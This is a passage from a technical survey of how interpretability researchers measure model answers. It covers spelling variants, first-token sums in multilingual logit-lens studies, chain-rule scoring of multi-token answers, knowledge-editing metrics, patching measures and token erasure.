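A separate part of the study measures when facts emerge during training, and it also uses the probability of a single first token. A fact counts as learned once this probability, adjusted for chance and averaged over differently worded prompts, exceeds 0.6. If a model divided a probability of 0.9 equally between two spellings, the fact would not count as learned, because each spelling would receive only 0.45. Most tasks have prompts that specify the answer format, so such even splits should be uncommon, but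 adding the probabilities of the spellings would avoid the problem.

### Output tokens in attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how information flows from the words of a prompt through a model's internal features to its output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) describes the method. It replaces the MLP layers with a more interpretable substitute made of features, many of which respond to a recognizable word or concept. It also holds the attention patterns and other nonlinear parts fixed for one prompt, so each feature's input is an exact sum of the contributions that reach it.

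In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model has to complete the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N. The graph starts at the output token "DAG" and works backwards. Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, and the researchers group these by hand because all that matters for this prompt is that the word begins with D. They tried automated methods, but none covered all the kinds of groups they needed. The grouping applies to features inside the model, so the graph still explains the logit of one token.

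*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is a software library that builds such graphs for open models. By default, it selects the most probable output tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, with a maximum of ten. Its documentation does not describe merging different spellings, so " red" and "Red" would presumably become two output nodes. In the marble example, the ten nodes would include all four colour tokens and six unrelated ones.

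Separate nodes can be useful. A feature that represents the colour should have positive connections to both spellings of red, whereas one that detects the start of a sentence should have a more positive connection to "Red" than to " red". Merging the spellings would partly hide this second feature. But a researcher who follows only the connections to " red" may mistake a feature that affects spacing or capitalization for one that carries information about the marble.

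The library also accepts custom targets, which can be specific logits or directions in the model's internal space. One suitable direction is the gradient of the set logit for red (0.75 times the unembedding vector of " red" plus 0.25 times that of "Red") minus the corresponding average for blue. The graph would then divide this linear target exactly, but the target is the difference between the weighted means, −0.27 in this example, not the set-logit difference of +0.08. Checking an explanation from such a graph therefore requires intervening in the original model and recalculating the two sums.

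### Variants that are different words

A rule that ignores capitals combines "US" with "us". After "The decision matters to", a model might assign a probability of 0.30 to " us" and 0.05 to " US", as in "US allies". The sum, 0.35, is the correct probability that the next token is one of the two, but not that it refers to the country. "Polish" and "polish" cause the same problem, as do "May" and "may".

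Tokens that differ only in a leading space can also belong to different words, as in many of the pairs Schäfer and colleagues inspected. After the letters "ti", the token "red" completes "tired" and has nothing to do with colour. Most prompts end after a whole word or a punctuation mark, where this can't happen. An unspaced token after a word would produce something like "isred", which should have very low probability, so including it in a sum is harmless.

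The set of variants should depend on the prompt as well as the word. A researcher can append each candidate token to the prompt, read the resulting text, and exclude tokens that produce a different word. Even a single token can be ambiguous, since " red" may begin "red herring", but adding variants doesn't make this worse unless they bring in new meanings.

### Unequal sets

Two answers may also have different numbers of variants, as Land and Meister found when they counted variants of common words in GPT-4's tokenizer. Adding the probabilities of all variants can favour the answer with more of them.

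The clearest case is an intervention that damages the model so badly that all tokens become equally probable. An answer with six forms has six times the probability of an answer with one, so the set-logit difference is log 6 ≈ 1.79 in its favour. If each answer were measured by a single token, the difference would be zero.

Less extreme cases are probably more common. A tokenizer might store "Cedar" as one token but split "Spruce". If a chat model began its reply with a capital, the sum would include the probability of "Cedar" but not "Spruce". The model would appear to favor cedar even if both answers were equally likely.

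Correcting each sum by dividing it by the number of forms penalizes an answer for having rare forms in the vocabulary. If "BLUE" is a token with almost no probability, it adds almost nothing to the sum for blue but still raises the divisor. It is safer to use only forms that are single tokens for both answers and to choose answers for which these include the form the prompt calls for. A control prompt with the same two sets can show whether one answer already has an advantage.

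### Fixing the set before the experiment

In the marble example, a researcher could conclude that blue is more probable by comparing the spaced tokens or taking the maximum, or that red is more probable by comparing the capitalized tokens, where it leads five to one, or taking the sum. If someone tries several sets of spellings and reports the one with the strongest effect, ordinary variation between spellings will sometimes look like a finding. Choosing the best spelling separately for every prompt causes the same problem on a larger scale.

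It is reasonable to make some adjustments based on a model's behaviour. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* used lower-case names of musical instruments for OLMo-2-7B ("guitar" instead of "Guitar") because the model did substantially better on them before any intervention. That choice did not depend on which components turned out to matter, so it is much less risky than selecting a spelling after seeing the patching results. However, the baseline accuracy then describes the model under favourable conditions. Ideally, researchers would make such choices on prompts outside the experiment.

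A study that combines variants should give readers enough information to repeat the calculation and to try another rule:

- the tokens in each set, with their numbers and with leading spaces visible, and the reason for any exclusion
- whether the researchers fixed the sets before the experiment
- the rule for combining tokens, including K for a top-K filter
- the total probability of all sets before any renormalization, with and without the intervention
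- the probability of each spelling in both conditions, so that a shift from " red" to "Red" is visible
- the main result for the single most natural token as well as for the sum

The last two items require no extra runs of the model. If the single token and the sum give different results, the individual probabilities usually show why. If the total is low, the most probable tokens outside the sets are also worth listing, because some may be the first pieces of spellings that the tokenizer splits.

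## Counting the first pieces of a word across languages

The variant sets described above contain only whole words. This works for common English words, but a tokenizer built mostly from English text splits so many words in other languages that a study comparing languages would have few left to use. Researchers studying whether multilingual models work in English internally have therefore also counted any token that could begin the right word.

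### From French to Chinese by way of English

English makes up about 90% of Llama-2's training text and Chinese only 0.13%, yet the model can translate a French word into Chinese. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, investigated whether it passes through English on the way. They used three tasks, described here with Chinese as the target language:

- In the translation task, the prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur" (flower), for the model to translate.
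- In the repetition task, both words in each pair are the same Chinese word, so the model only has to copy.
- In the cloze task, the model names the thing that a sentence describes, for example something that people often give as a gift and that grows in gardens.

Every prompt ends with an opening quotation mark, so the answer should begin at the next token. Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens at the quotation mark after every layer and recorded the probabilities of the correct Chinese word and its English translation.

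In the translation and cloze tasks, neither the English nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English word then rose sharply and declined, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the lens gave an almost uniform distribution up to layer 40 when the model translated into Chinese. English led from layer 41 to 70, and Chinese led in the last ten layers. The same order appeared with German, French and Russian as target languages.

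### The starting-token sum

To get these probabilities, Wendler and colleagues define Start(w) as the set of all vocabulary tokens that could begin the word w. It contains every prefix of the word that is a token, with and without a leading space. For Chinese and Russian, it also contains the token for the first byte of the word's UTF-8 encoding. The probability of a language ℓ is the sum over this set:

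P(lang = ℓ) = Σ P(t), for all t in Start(w)

| Version of the word | Tokens in the sum |
|---|---|
| English "flower" | "f", "fl", "flow" and the prefixes with a leading space, up to " flower" |
| Chinese 花 | 花 and the byte E8 |

The character 花 ("flower") has the UTF-8 bytes E8, 8A and B1, and only E8 can come first. The sum over possible first tokens misses very little, because every way of spelling "flower" must begin with one of them.

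To keep the case simple, Wendler and colleagues searched Llama-2's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words whose English translation is also a single token. They then translated these words into the other languages and discarded any translation that shared a starting token with the English word. For example, they discarded "photographier" because it begins with "photo", like "photograph".

| Language | Words in the repetition and cloze tasks | Single tokens |
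|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 139 | 139 |
| German | 104 | 45 |
| French | 56 | 31 |
| Russian | 115 | 15 |
| Estonian (smallest model only) | 99 | 1 |

French probably lost the most words because many French words begin with the same letter as their English translation. If one shared first letter is enough to exclude a target, "fleur" can only be a source word, because "flower" also begins with "f". German nouns are capitalized, so "Buch" and "book" begin with different tokens, which may be why more German words remained.

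### What else begins with "f"

The token "f" can also begin "fruit", "family" and "for". The byte E8 begins all 4,096 characters from U+8000 to U+8FFF, including 草 ("grass") and 说 ("say"). This range is about a fifth of the main Unicode block for Chinese characters. The starting-token sum counts all of this probability toward "flower". An exact figure would require multiplying the probability of each piece by the probability that the rest of the word follows.

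Suppose the lens gives these probabilities at some middle layer:

| Token | Probability | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| " flower" | 0.15 | English |
| " f" | 0.20 | English |
| 花 | 0.25 | Chinese |
| Byte E8 | 0.05 | Chinese |

The sums are 0.35 for English and 0.30 for Chinese, so English appears to lead. If we count only whole words, Chinese leads by 0.25 to 0.15. The sum gives the wrong answer if the model was about to write " fruit", and we can't tell from this distribution alone whether it was.

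Discarding words that share a starting token with English doesn't prevent overcounting. It keeps one token from counting for both versions of the same word, but "f" stays in the English sum even if it could begin other words. The English sum also includes several more tokens than the Chinese sum, so any overcounting is likely to favour the study's main conclusion.

The effect seems to have been small in this case. In the early layers, where the distribution is almost uniform over 32,000 tokens, ten extra tokens add only about 0.03%. In the middle layers, the most probable token in the paper's "fleur" example is the whole word "flower", not a fragment. Wendler and colleagues report that the source-language word had zero probability throughout. If they calculated this with the same sum, "f" and "fl", which also begin "fleur", can't have had much probability.

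The single-token words are a stricter test. For Chinese and English, the main text defines the probability of a language as that of one token, although the appendix uses the same pair to illustrate the sum. Under the main text's definition, English comes first in translation into Chinese and in the Chinese cloze task, but not in Chinese repetition, where the probability of Chinese rises together with that of English or faster. The results for German, French and Russian depend on partial tokens, because Wendler and colleagues averaged over all the words in each language and did not plot the single-token ones separately. With only 15 such words in Russian, separate curves would have been noisy.

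Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is less pronounced where a language has its own whole-word tokens, which would explain the Chinese repetition result. Estonian is a counterexample, because Llama-2 has a single token for only one of the 99 Estonian words, yet Estonian also overtook English in the middle layers of the repetition task. The sum may be part of the reason, since the short first pieces of split words can pick up probability from other words. In the Estonian cloze task, the correct word had a probability of 0% after the last layer but slightly above 0% in the middle layers, where the lens showed English. Other words with the same first letters could produce this pattern.

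### Testing the result without partial tokens

In *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced the sum over first tokens with the probability of the whole word, computed as the product of the probabilities the lens gave to its successive tokens at the same layer. This distinguishes words that start the same way. "Music" is 音乐 in Chinese and 音楽 in Japanese, so a sum over first tokens would count 音 for both languages, but the product also depends on the second character.

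Llama-2 still favoured English in its middle layers on cloze tasks in Japanese, Chinese, French and Arabic. Models trained from the start on similar amounts of English and another language mostly favoured the other language. One exception was the French model Lucie-7B, which sometimes gave English words a higher probability, probably because some of them are also French words.

This makes it unlikely that partial tokens alone produced the English phase in Llama-2. However, each additional token can only lower the product, so words that the tokenizer splits into many pieces look less probable than single-token English words.

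A measure that doesn't rely on particular words avoids both problems. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all tokens in a script and, separately, of English function words. In translation from English to Norwegian Nynorsk, the total probability of English function words rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. In translation from English to Russian, the total for Cyrillic tokens stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 until layer 23, reached 0.38 at layer 24 and ended at 0.97. Activation patching indicated a similar order. These examples are weaker evidence for a detour through English than translation from French to Chinese, because English was the source language. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) tracks translations of the same word in nine languages. The English translation generally had a higher log probability, even when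 English was neither the source nor the target.

### Synonyms, romanized words and thresholds

Other researchers kept the logit lens but changed what counts as a match. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, also counted synonyms from a multilingual dictionary. Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *RomanLens*, looked for words from non-Latin scripts spelled in Latin letters, such as "darwaza" for the Hindi word for door. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, compared a model with balanced multilingual training to models trained mainly on English or adapted to Chinese. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, studied free text instead of single-word answers.

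| Study | What counts as a match | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Wendler and colleagues | Tokens that could begin the word | No starting token in common with English |
| Dumas and colleagues | Tokens that could begin the word or a synonym | No token in more than one of the compared sets |
| Saji and colleagues | Pieces of the romanized word | Probability above 0.1 |
| Trinley and colleagues | The word and its synonyms in 13 languages | Threshold of 0.1, and words chosen for low token overlap |
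| Schut and colleagues | The English equivalent among the tokens decoded from the layers | Separate figures for words with the same spelling in both languages |

Counting synonyms reduces the risk of missing a correct answer, since a model asked for the French word for "shop" might reasonably write "magasin", "boutique" or "commerce". But each synonym adds starting tokens, which increases the chance of counting probability that belongs to an unrelated word. Dumas and colleagues forbid shared tokens, but this solves the problem only for the sets being compared.

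Saji and colleagues used the lens at every token of the answer. They counted the romanized word and its prefixes as matches at the first token, any substring in the middle of the word, and the whole word and its suffixes at the last token. "Darwaza" has seven prefixes and seven suffixes but 26 different substrings, including "a" and "ar", although only those in the model's vocabulary can match. Chance matches are therefore more likely in the middle of a word. They report that romanized pieces become more prominent as the model writes the word. Comparing the first token with the last is the fairer test of this.

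They chose a threshold of 0.1 because it separated true from false matches better than 0.05 or 0.01. A threshold removes improbable tokens but can't show which word a probable token belongs to. When Llama-2 translated "flower" into romanized Malayalam, the lens showed the tokens "push" and "poo". "Poo" and "pushpam", which begins with "push", are both Malayalam words for flower, and "push" and "poo" are also English words. The Malayalam reading is much more plausible in this prompt, but that judgement comes from the context.

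The threshold also partly determines how many languages count as active in the study by Trinley and colleagues. If several languages each had a probability of 0.08, none would count. The study found that Aya-23-8B activated several languages, including Japanese, in layers 20 to 27 when translating from English to Chinese. In Llama 3.1-8B, English had the highest probability until the final layers. Across 54 translation tasks, the paper reports significant differences between the two models for eight of the 13 languages, but lists only seven. English was still the strongest language inside Aya-23, so the result supports the claim that other languages were also active more than the claim that English had lost its special role.

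The Japanese signal is difficult to interpret because some characters, such as 花 ("flower"), have the same meaning in Chinese and Japanese. A model about to write Chinese could therefore appear to activate Japanese. The dataset keeps overlap low, but 13 languages form 78 pairs in which tokens might coincide. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) avoids the problem by reporting tokens only as English or non-English, because Japanese and Chinese could not be separated at the token level.

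Schut and colleagues had four models write 720 sentences each and checked, for each word, whether its English equivalent appeared in the tokens decoded from the layers. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words with Gemma-2-27B, 69% with Mixtral-8x22B, 55% with Llama-3.1-70B and 41% with Aya-23-35B. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but grammatical words such as "the" rarely did in Llama and Aya.

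This method doesn't add up prefixes, but it can't use words that are spelled the same in both languages. One of the paper's examples, from a Dutch sentence, is "fruit", which is both the English and the Dutch word. Mandarin is the least affected of the four languages because its script rules out such coincidences. The percentages also can't be compared with the probabilities in the Llama-2 study, because they give the share of words for which English appeared at all, and each layer is another chance for an English word to appear.

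### When a different lens shows a different language

Even with a well-chosen target, the results depend on the method that produces the probabilities. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied the starting-token sum to translations between languages other than English. English competed strongly in Llama-2-7B, less in Aya-23-8B and least in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three. Unlike Wendler and colleagues, they kept words that share a starting token with English, so some probability could count for both languages when the target was French or Spanish.

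They then generated short continuations from the models' intermediate layers and used a classifier to identify the language. The ordinary logit lens produced much more English here than in the translation task. The tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer so that its output resembles the final prediction, favoured the language of the prompt. Wendler and colleagues had avoided the tuned lens because this training could remove the English signal. A method that compares hidden states with typical states for each language, without decoding any tokens, also detected less English than the ordinary lens did.

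*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) shows that the text used to fit a lens can change its results. It fitted the same type of lens once to English text and once to Chinese text, then applied both versions to the same hidden states. On 39 of 80 prompts with a Qwen model, the most common script across layers was Latin with the English version and Chinese with the Chinese version.

Wendler and colleagues found that the hidden states of the largest model were only weakly aligned with the token vectors in the unembedding matrix until about layer 70, so they contained much information that the lens can't show. They concluded that the middle layers represent concepts that lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones, which is different from translating into English first. Schut and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion. When they changed the topic of a model's non-English text by adding a vector to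 its hidden states, vectors derived from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from the output language.

Activation patching can test this without a lens, because it measures the model's final output. Dumas and colleagues paired a prompt that translates "book" from German to Italian with one that translates "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the last position from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. In Llama-2-7B, patching before layer 12 left the answer as the Chinese word for lemon. From layer 12 to about layer 16 the answer was "limone", the Italian word for lemon, and after that it was "libro", the Italian word for book. The model apparently determined the output language before the concept. The compared sets must not share tokens, because "limone" and "libro" both begin with "li", and if the sums for both words included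 this piece, its probability would not show which word the model was predicting.

In another experiment, Dumas and colleagues replaced the hidden states of the word to be translated with an average over prompts in several languages. Llama-2-7B then translated the word better than before, although the average should have been hard to use if the model stored a separate version of each concept for each language.

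## Answers that take several tokens

Telling "limone" from "libro" requires a score that includes the tokens after "li".

### The chain rule and the first-token proxy

The chain rule multiplies the probability of each token given everything before it. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens a₁ to aₙ:

P(a₁, …, aₙ | x) = P(a₁ | x) × P(a₂ | x, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | x, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

The logarithm of this product is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities, which is easier to work with because the products for long answers are tiny.

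A researcher can get the probability of each answer token by appending the answer to the prompt and running the model once, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes. The output at the last prompt token gives the probability of a₁, the output at a₁ gives the probability of a₂, and so on. This is teacher forcing, a technique from training in which the model always receives the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have generated different ones.

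Suppose a prompt asks for a city, and the model gives these probabilities:

| First token | Probability | Second token | Probability after the first | Complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " Paris" | 0.35 | none | | 0.35 |
| " New" | 0.60 | " York" | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| " New" | 0.60 | " Delhi" | 0.4 | 0.24 |

The first-token proxy scores a whole answer by the probability of its first token. Here it ranks " New" first with a probability of 0.60, although Paris is the most probable complete answer. It also gives New York and New Delhi the same score, so it would not detect an intervention that changed the model's answer from one to the other.

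The model's answer depends on the decoding method. Paris is the most frequent answer if the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, but greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, produces "New York".

The first token's probability is an upper bound on the probability of the whole token sequence, because no factor in the chain rule exceeds 1. If " New" had a probability of only 0.30, Paris would be more probable than both other cities, however probable their second tokens were. The bound applies to this token sequence but not to the string, because other segmentations of the string may start with a different token.

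### When the first token is enough

Studies of factual recall often use the proxy. *Beyond Patching* (2026), which looks for circuits in GPT-2 small, adopts it as a convention for answers with several tokens. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examines questions with several correct answers and reads the logit of each answer's first token.

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to add four-digit numbers, with one token per digit. They replaced about 5% of the sums in the training data with wrong ones, such as 7143 instead of 5485 for 3012+2473. The models memorized the wrong sums but still learned to add, and Du and colleagues studied how the two abilities interact. They analysed only the first digit of each sum and gave reasons for doing so.

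Their main reason is that the first digit largely settled the rest. When they appended the correct first digit to a prompt for which the model had memorized a wrong sum, the model completed the correct sum almost perfectly. They also found by activation patching that the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first digit, influenced the prediction most. This second reason is weaker because they measured the influence on the first digit's logit, so the experiment couldn't show which positions matter for later digits.

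The proxy also works here because Du and colleagues built the data so that every digit of a wrong sum differs from the corresponding digit of the correct one. The first digit therefore always shows whether the model is adding or repeating a memorized answer. In ordinary arithmetic, the first digit can be right even when the sum is wrong, as when a model writes 5475 instead of 5485. For a second task, about relationships between fictional people, Du and colleagues added every name to the vocabulary as a single token, so the first token is the whole answer.

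Some evidence suggests that the first token of an answer is usually the hardest to predict. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) tracked the predictions of intermediate layers and found that later tokens of an answer, given the tokens before them, became the top prediction at earlier layers than the first token did. But the main choice can still come at the second token, as with " York" and " Delhi" after "New". Using the first token as a proxy for the whole answer is reasonable if the answers being compared start with different tokens and the first token nearly determines the rest. Both conditions are easy to check before an experiment.

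### Scoring edited facts

Researchers in knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights to give it a new answer, have had to score longer answers from the start. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, a method that can, for example, change a model's answer for the location of the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris. ROME changes one MLP layer to raise the log probability of the new answer.

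Studies usually count an edit as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, according to *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025). If an edit lowered the old answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.001 and raised the new answer's to 0.002, it would count as successful, even though the model would almost certainly write something else. The paper instead requires an exact token match.

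Another common score is the share of the answer's tokens that the model ranks first under teacher forcing. For example, "Horacio Coppola" is an answer in a dataset from *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025). If the name has four tokens, a model that gets the first one wrong but predicts the other three when given the correct preceding tokens scores 75%. If the model had generated the answer on its own, it would have started a different name and probably matched none of the tokens.

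The error comes from averaging over tokens as if each were a separate question, not from teacher forcing alone. The chain rule uses the same inputs but multiplies the token probabilities, so if the first token has a probability of 0.001, the product can't exceed 0.001 however predictable the rest is.

Yang and colleagues tested how much this matters with Llama-3-8B on 3,000 questions. They scored five editing methods by the share of tokens that matched the target answer, first with the correct earlier tokens in the input and then with the tokens the model had generated itself.

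| Method | Question only, correct tokens | Question only, own tokens | With instructions, correct tokens | With instructions, own tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.937 | 0.800 |
| ROME | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.930 | 0.851 |
| MEMIT | 0.965 | 0.929 | 0.907 | 0.786 |
| GRACE | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.412 | 0.036 |
| WISE | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.838 | 0.592 |

When the prompt was just the question used for the edit, only WISE's score fell much. With task instructions before the question, all five methods lost at least 7 points, and GRACE fell from 0.41 to 0.04. Presumably, most of GRACE's matching tokens followed a beginning of the answer that the model would not have written itself.

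The paper's main result, a drop from about 96% in earlier evaluations to 38.5%, has other causes too. One is that editing studies cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. When Yang and colleagues let the model stop on its own, with another language model judging the answers, the score for WISE on plain questions dropped from 0.70 to 0.05. One edited model was supposed to answer "April 1st" and wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Scoring only the expected number of tokens would count this as correct, and so would the first-token proxy.

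Newer editing studies have adopted parts of this criticism. *HoReN* (2026) lets the model continue from its own tokens, but still fixes the length and gives credit for partial matches. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses free generation as a core measure. Free generation can also be too harsh a test. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) observes that most target answers have fewer than five tokens while evaluations often allow 512, so a model can answer correctly and still make mistakes in the many tokens that follow.

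Correct earlier text helps prediction even more when the target is a whole passage. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that, even before the model had learned any of the facts in a passage, the later ones looked easier to predict because the preceding sentences made them plausible.

### Patching with whole answers

Activation patching can use the chain rule directly. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* changes a bar chart so that the correct number changes, then restores activations from the original chart. S(a) is the summed log probability of answer a, and the measure compares the original answer with the one for the altered chart:

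M = S(original answer) − S(altered answer)

R = (M_patched − M_altered) / (M_original − M_altered)

For single-token answers, this is the normalized logit difference from the Eiffel Tower experiments. Suppose the answer changes from 31 to 36 and each digit is a token. Both numbers start with 3, so the first-token proxy gives a difference of zero in every run. In M, the shared term log P(3) cancels, so M measures only the model's preference between 1 and 6 after a 3. But M would not show that a patch had stopped the model from writing a 3, so the two sums are worth reporting separately.

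*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* proposes two measures that don't need a wrong answer for comparison. Both use KL divergence between the normal model's distribution P and the distribution Q after an intervention, always given the prompt. Next-token patching adds up the divergence at each position along the correct answer t*:

NextToken = KL(P(t₁) ‖ Q(t₁)) + Σᵢ KL(P(tᵢ | t*₁, …, t*ᵢ₋₁) ‖ Q(tᵢ | t*₁, …, t*ᵢ₋₁)), for i from 2 to n

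Joint-token patching compares the distributions over all sequences of n tokens. For two tokens, this is

JointToken = KL(P(t₁) ‖ Q(t₁)) + Σ P(t₁) × KL(P(t₂ | t₁) ‖ Q(t₂ | t₁)), summed over every possible t₁

Next-token patching and joint-token patching have the same first term. For the second token, next-token patching assumes the correct first token, while joint-token patching averages over all possible first tokens, weighted by how often the normal model would produce them.

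An intervention might affect only what follows " New", lowering " York" from 0.5 to 0.1 and raising " Delhi" from 0.4 to 0.8. The divergence at that position is 0.53. If the correct answer is New York, next-token patching gives 0.53. If it is Paris, next-token patching gives 0, because the correct answer does not contain " New". Joint-token patching gives 0.60 × 0.53 = 0.32 in both cases.

Next-token patching is therefore suited to studying one particular answer, while joint-token patching is suited to studying everything the model might write. The joint version requires a lot of computation. With GPT-2's vocabulary, an exact calculation for two-token answers needs the distribution after each of 50,257 first tokens. For three-token answers, it also needs the distribution after each of about 2.5 billion pairs. In practice, a researcher would have to approximate it, for example by sampling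 answers from the normal model.

Next-token patching can also hide how serious an early failure is. Suppose an intervention lowers " New" from 0.60 to 0.01 and moves the lost probability to " Paris", but leaves the probabilities after " New" unchanged. The first term is 2.1 and the second is 0, which is accurate for each position. But a researcher who looked only at the second token would conclude that the intervention had not affected " York", although the model would now almost never write it. In a long answer, averaging over positions would make the failure look minor.

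The paper used next-token patching to study how Gemma-2-2B adds numbers with one to eight digits. It ranked the connections between the model's components by their effect and found roughly five groups of similar rankings, which depended on the lengths of the two numbers. Longer answers add terms for later digits to the measure, which could create some of the differences between groups. It can't explain all of them, because problems with the longer number first fell into different groups from problems with the longer number second, though their answers have about the same length. The model's accuracy when it wrote answers freely also differed between these two kinds of problem, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

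### Comparing answers of different lengths

Each additional token adds a log probability of zero or less, so longer answers tend to have lower total log probabilities. The total correctly measures how likely the model is to write an answer, but it is a problem if a researcher wants to know which of several answers the model favours apart from their length. In an editing test, for instance, a one-token new answer has an advantage over a three-token old one.

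A common correction divides the sum by the number of tokens. For the three cities, this changes which one comes first:

| Answer | Summed log probability | Per token | Per character, with spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| " Paris" | −1.05 | −1.05 | −0.17 |
| " New York" | −1.20 | −0.60 | −0.13 |
| " New Delhi" | −1.43 | −0.71 | −0.14 |

Paris has the highest sum but the lowest average by either method. The second token of each longer answer is fairly predictable after " New", which raises that answer's average.

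The average log-probability per token also depends on the tokenizer. Suppose a different tokenizer splits " Paris" into " Par" and "is", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.35 and 1. The probability of the answer is still 0.35, but its average rises from −1.05 to −0.52, which puts Paris first again. Splitting a word into more tokens can therefore improve its score even if the model is no more likely to produce it.

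Dividing by characters or bytes avoids this, because neither count changes with the tokenizer, but no divisor makes answers in different languages fully comparable. The two counts are the same for plain English, where each letter takes one byte, but they differ in other scripts. "Париж", Russian for Paris, has five letters but ten bytes. If it had the same log probability as "Paris", the two words would score equally per character, but the Russian word's average per byte would be only half as far below zero. Dividing by characters also treats languages differently, because one Chinese character can express a whole English word. The log probability of "flower" would be divided by six, and that of 花, which means the same thing, by one.

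Choosing answers of equal length in the first place is safer. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) compared eight-word sentences. Equal word counts don't guarantee equal token counts, but they limit the difference. Length matters less when a researcher compares the same answer across several runs, because its length stays the same.

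Answers are also harder to compare when one is the beginning of another, as "New York" is of "New York City". The chain rule gives the probability that the text starts with "New York", which includes every case where it continues to "New York City", so the shorter answer can never have the lower sum of log probabilities. Adding the token that ends the answer, such as a full stop or closing quotation mark, makes the two mutually exclusive. However, the score then also depends on how likely the model is to use that punctuation, which a researcher may have to handle like any other choice between variants.

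### What single-token datasets leave out

Researchers can avoid these decisions by keeping only single-token answers, but those are mostly frequent words in languages that the tokenizer's training text covered well. In the Llama-2 study of translation, this rule would have removed nearly all the Estonian words.

Many studies also drop facts that the model gets wrong. *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) kept a fact only if the model's next predicted token was the correct answer:

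| Relation | Facts at the start | Left with Mistral-7B | Left with Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | 253 | 230 | 230 |
| Person and instrument | 513 | 280 | 365 |
| Pokémon and its evolution | 44 | 8 | 25 |

The filter probably accepted the first piece of a longer name, since 230 capitals are unlikely to all be single tokens in vocabularies of this size. If so, most of the lost facts were removed because a model didn't know them or started the answer differently. A filter that also required single tokens would remove more facts, and the counts alone would not show whether a fact was removed because the model didn't know it or because the tokenizer split its answer.

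Testing only single-token answers can change a finding about how models work. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, correct single-token answers first appeared at layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B, but the first token of longer answers appeared only at layer 25 in both. A researcher who generalized from the single-token answers would place the recall of longer ones five to ten layers too early.

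The paper suggests that longer answers take more layers because the model has to anticipate their later tokens. But names that a tokenizer splits are also rarer, so the model may have learned less about them. Testing the same word both whole and split could help separate the two explanations. GPT-J's tokenizer, for example, keeps "dictionary" whole after a space but splits it when it directly follows a quotation mark.

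## Reading multi-token concepts from inside the model

Researchers can use the chain rule to score an answer they have already chosen, from the model's output probabilities. But some concepts contribute to an answer without being written. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, give the example of a prompt that asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", a model presumably has to work out that the object is a black hole, but those words are in neither the prompt nor the answer, so a researcher can look for the concept only in the hidden states.

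### Why a lens shows "black" without "hole"

The logit lens uses the unembedding matrix, which has rows for " black" and " hole" but none for "black hole". In the example from Gong and colleagues, a lens applied to layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B ranks "black" eighth. That token could stand for a black hole, black coffee or the colour. The token " hole" may not rank highly, because the model would generate it one position later.

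Averaging the two rows doesn't solve this. The dot product of a hidden state with the average of two rows is the average of the two logits. If " black" has a logit of 8, and " hole" and " coffee" each have a logit of 2, then "black hole", "hole black" and "black coffee" all score 5.

A readout for whole concepts therefore needs a separate vector for each concept. Such a vector can exist only if models represent a word or phrase as a unit, and some evidence suggests that they do.

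### Token erasure

Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into n+ort+he+astern, and none of these pieces relates to directions. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) studied what happens to such pieces inside Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a hidden state as input, to identify a nearby token. For example, one probe might identify the current token from the hidden state at layer 5, and another the token before it. They trained the probes on 428,000 tokens of ordinary text.

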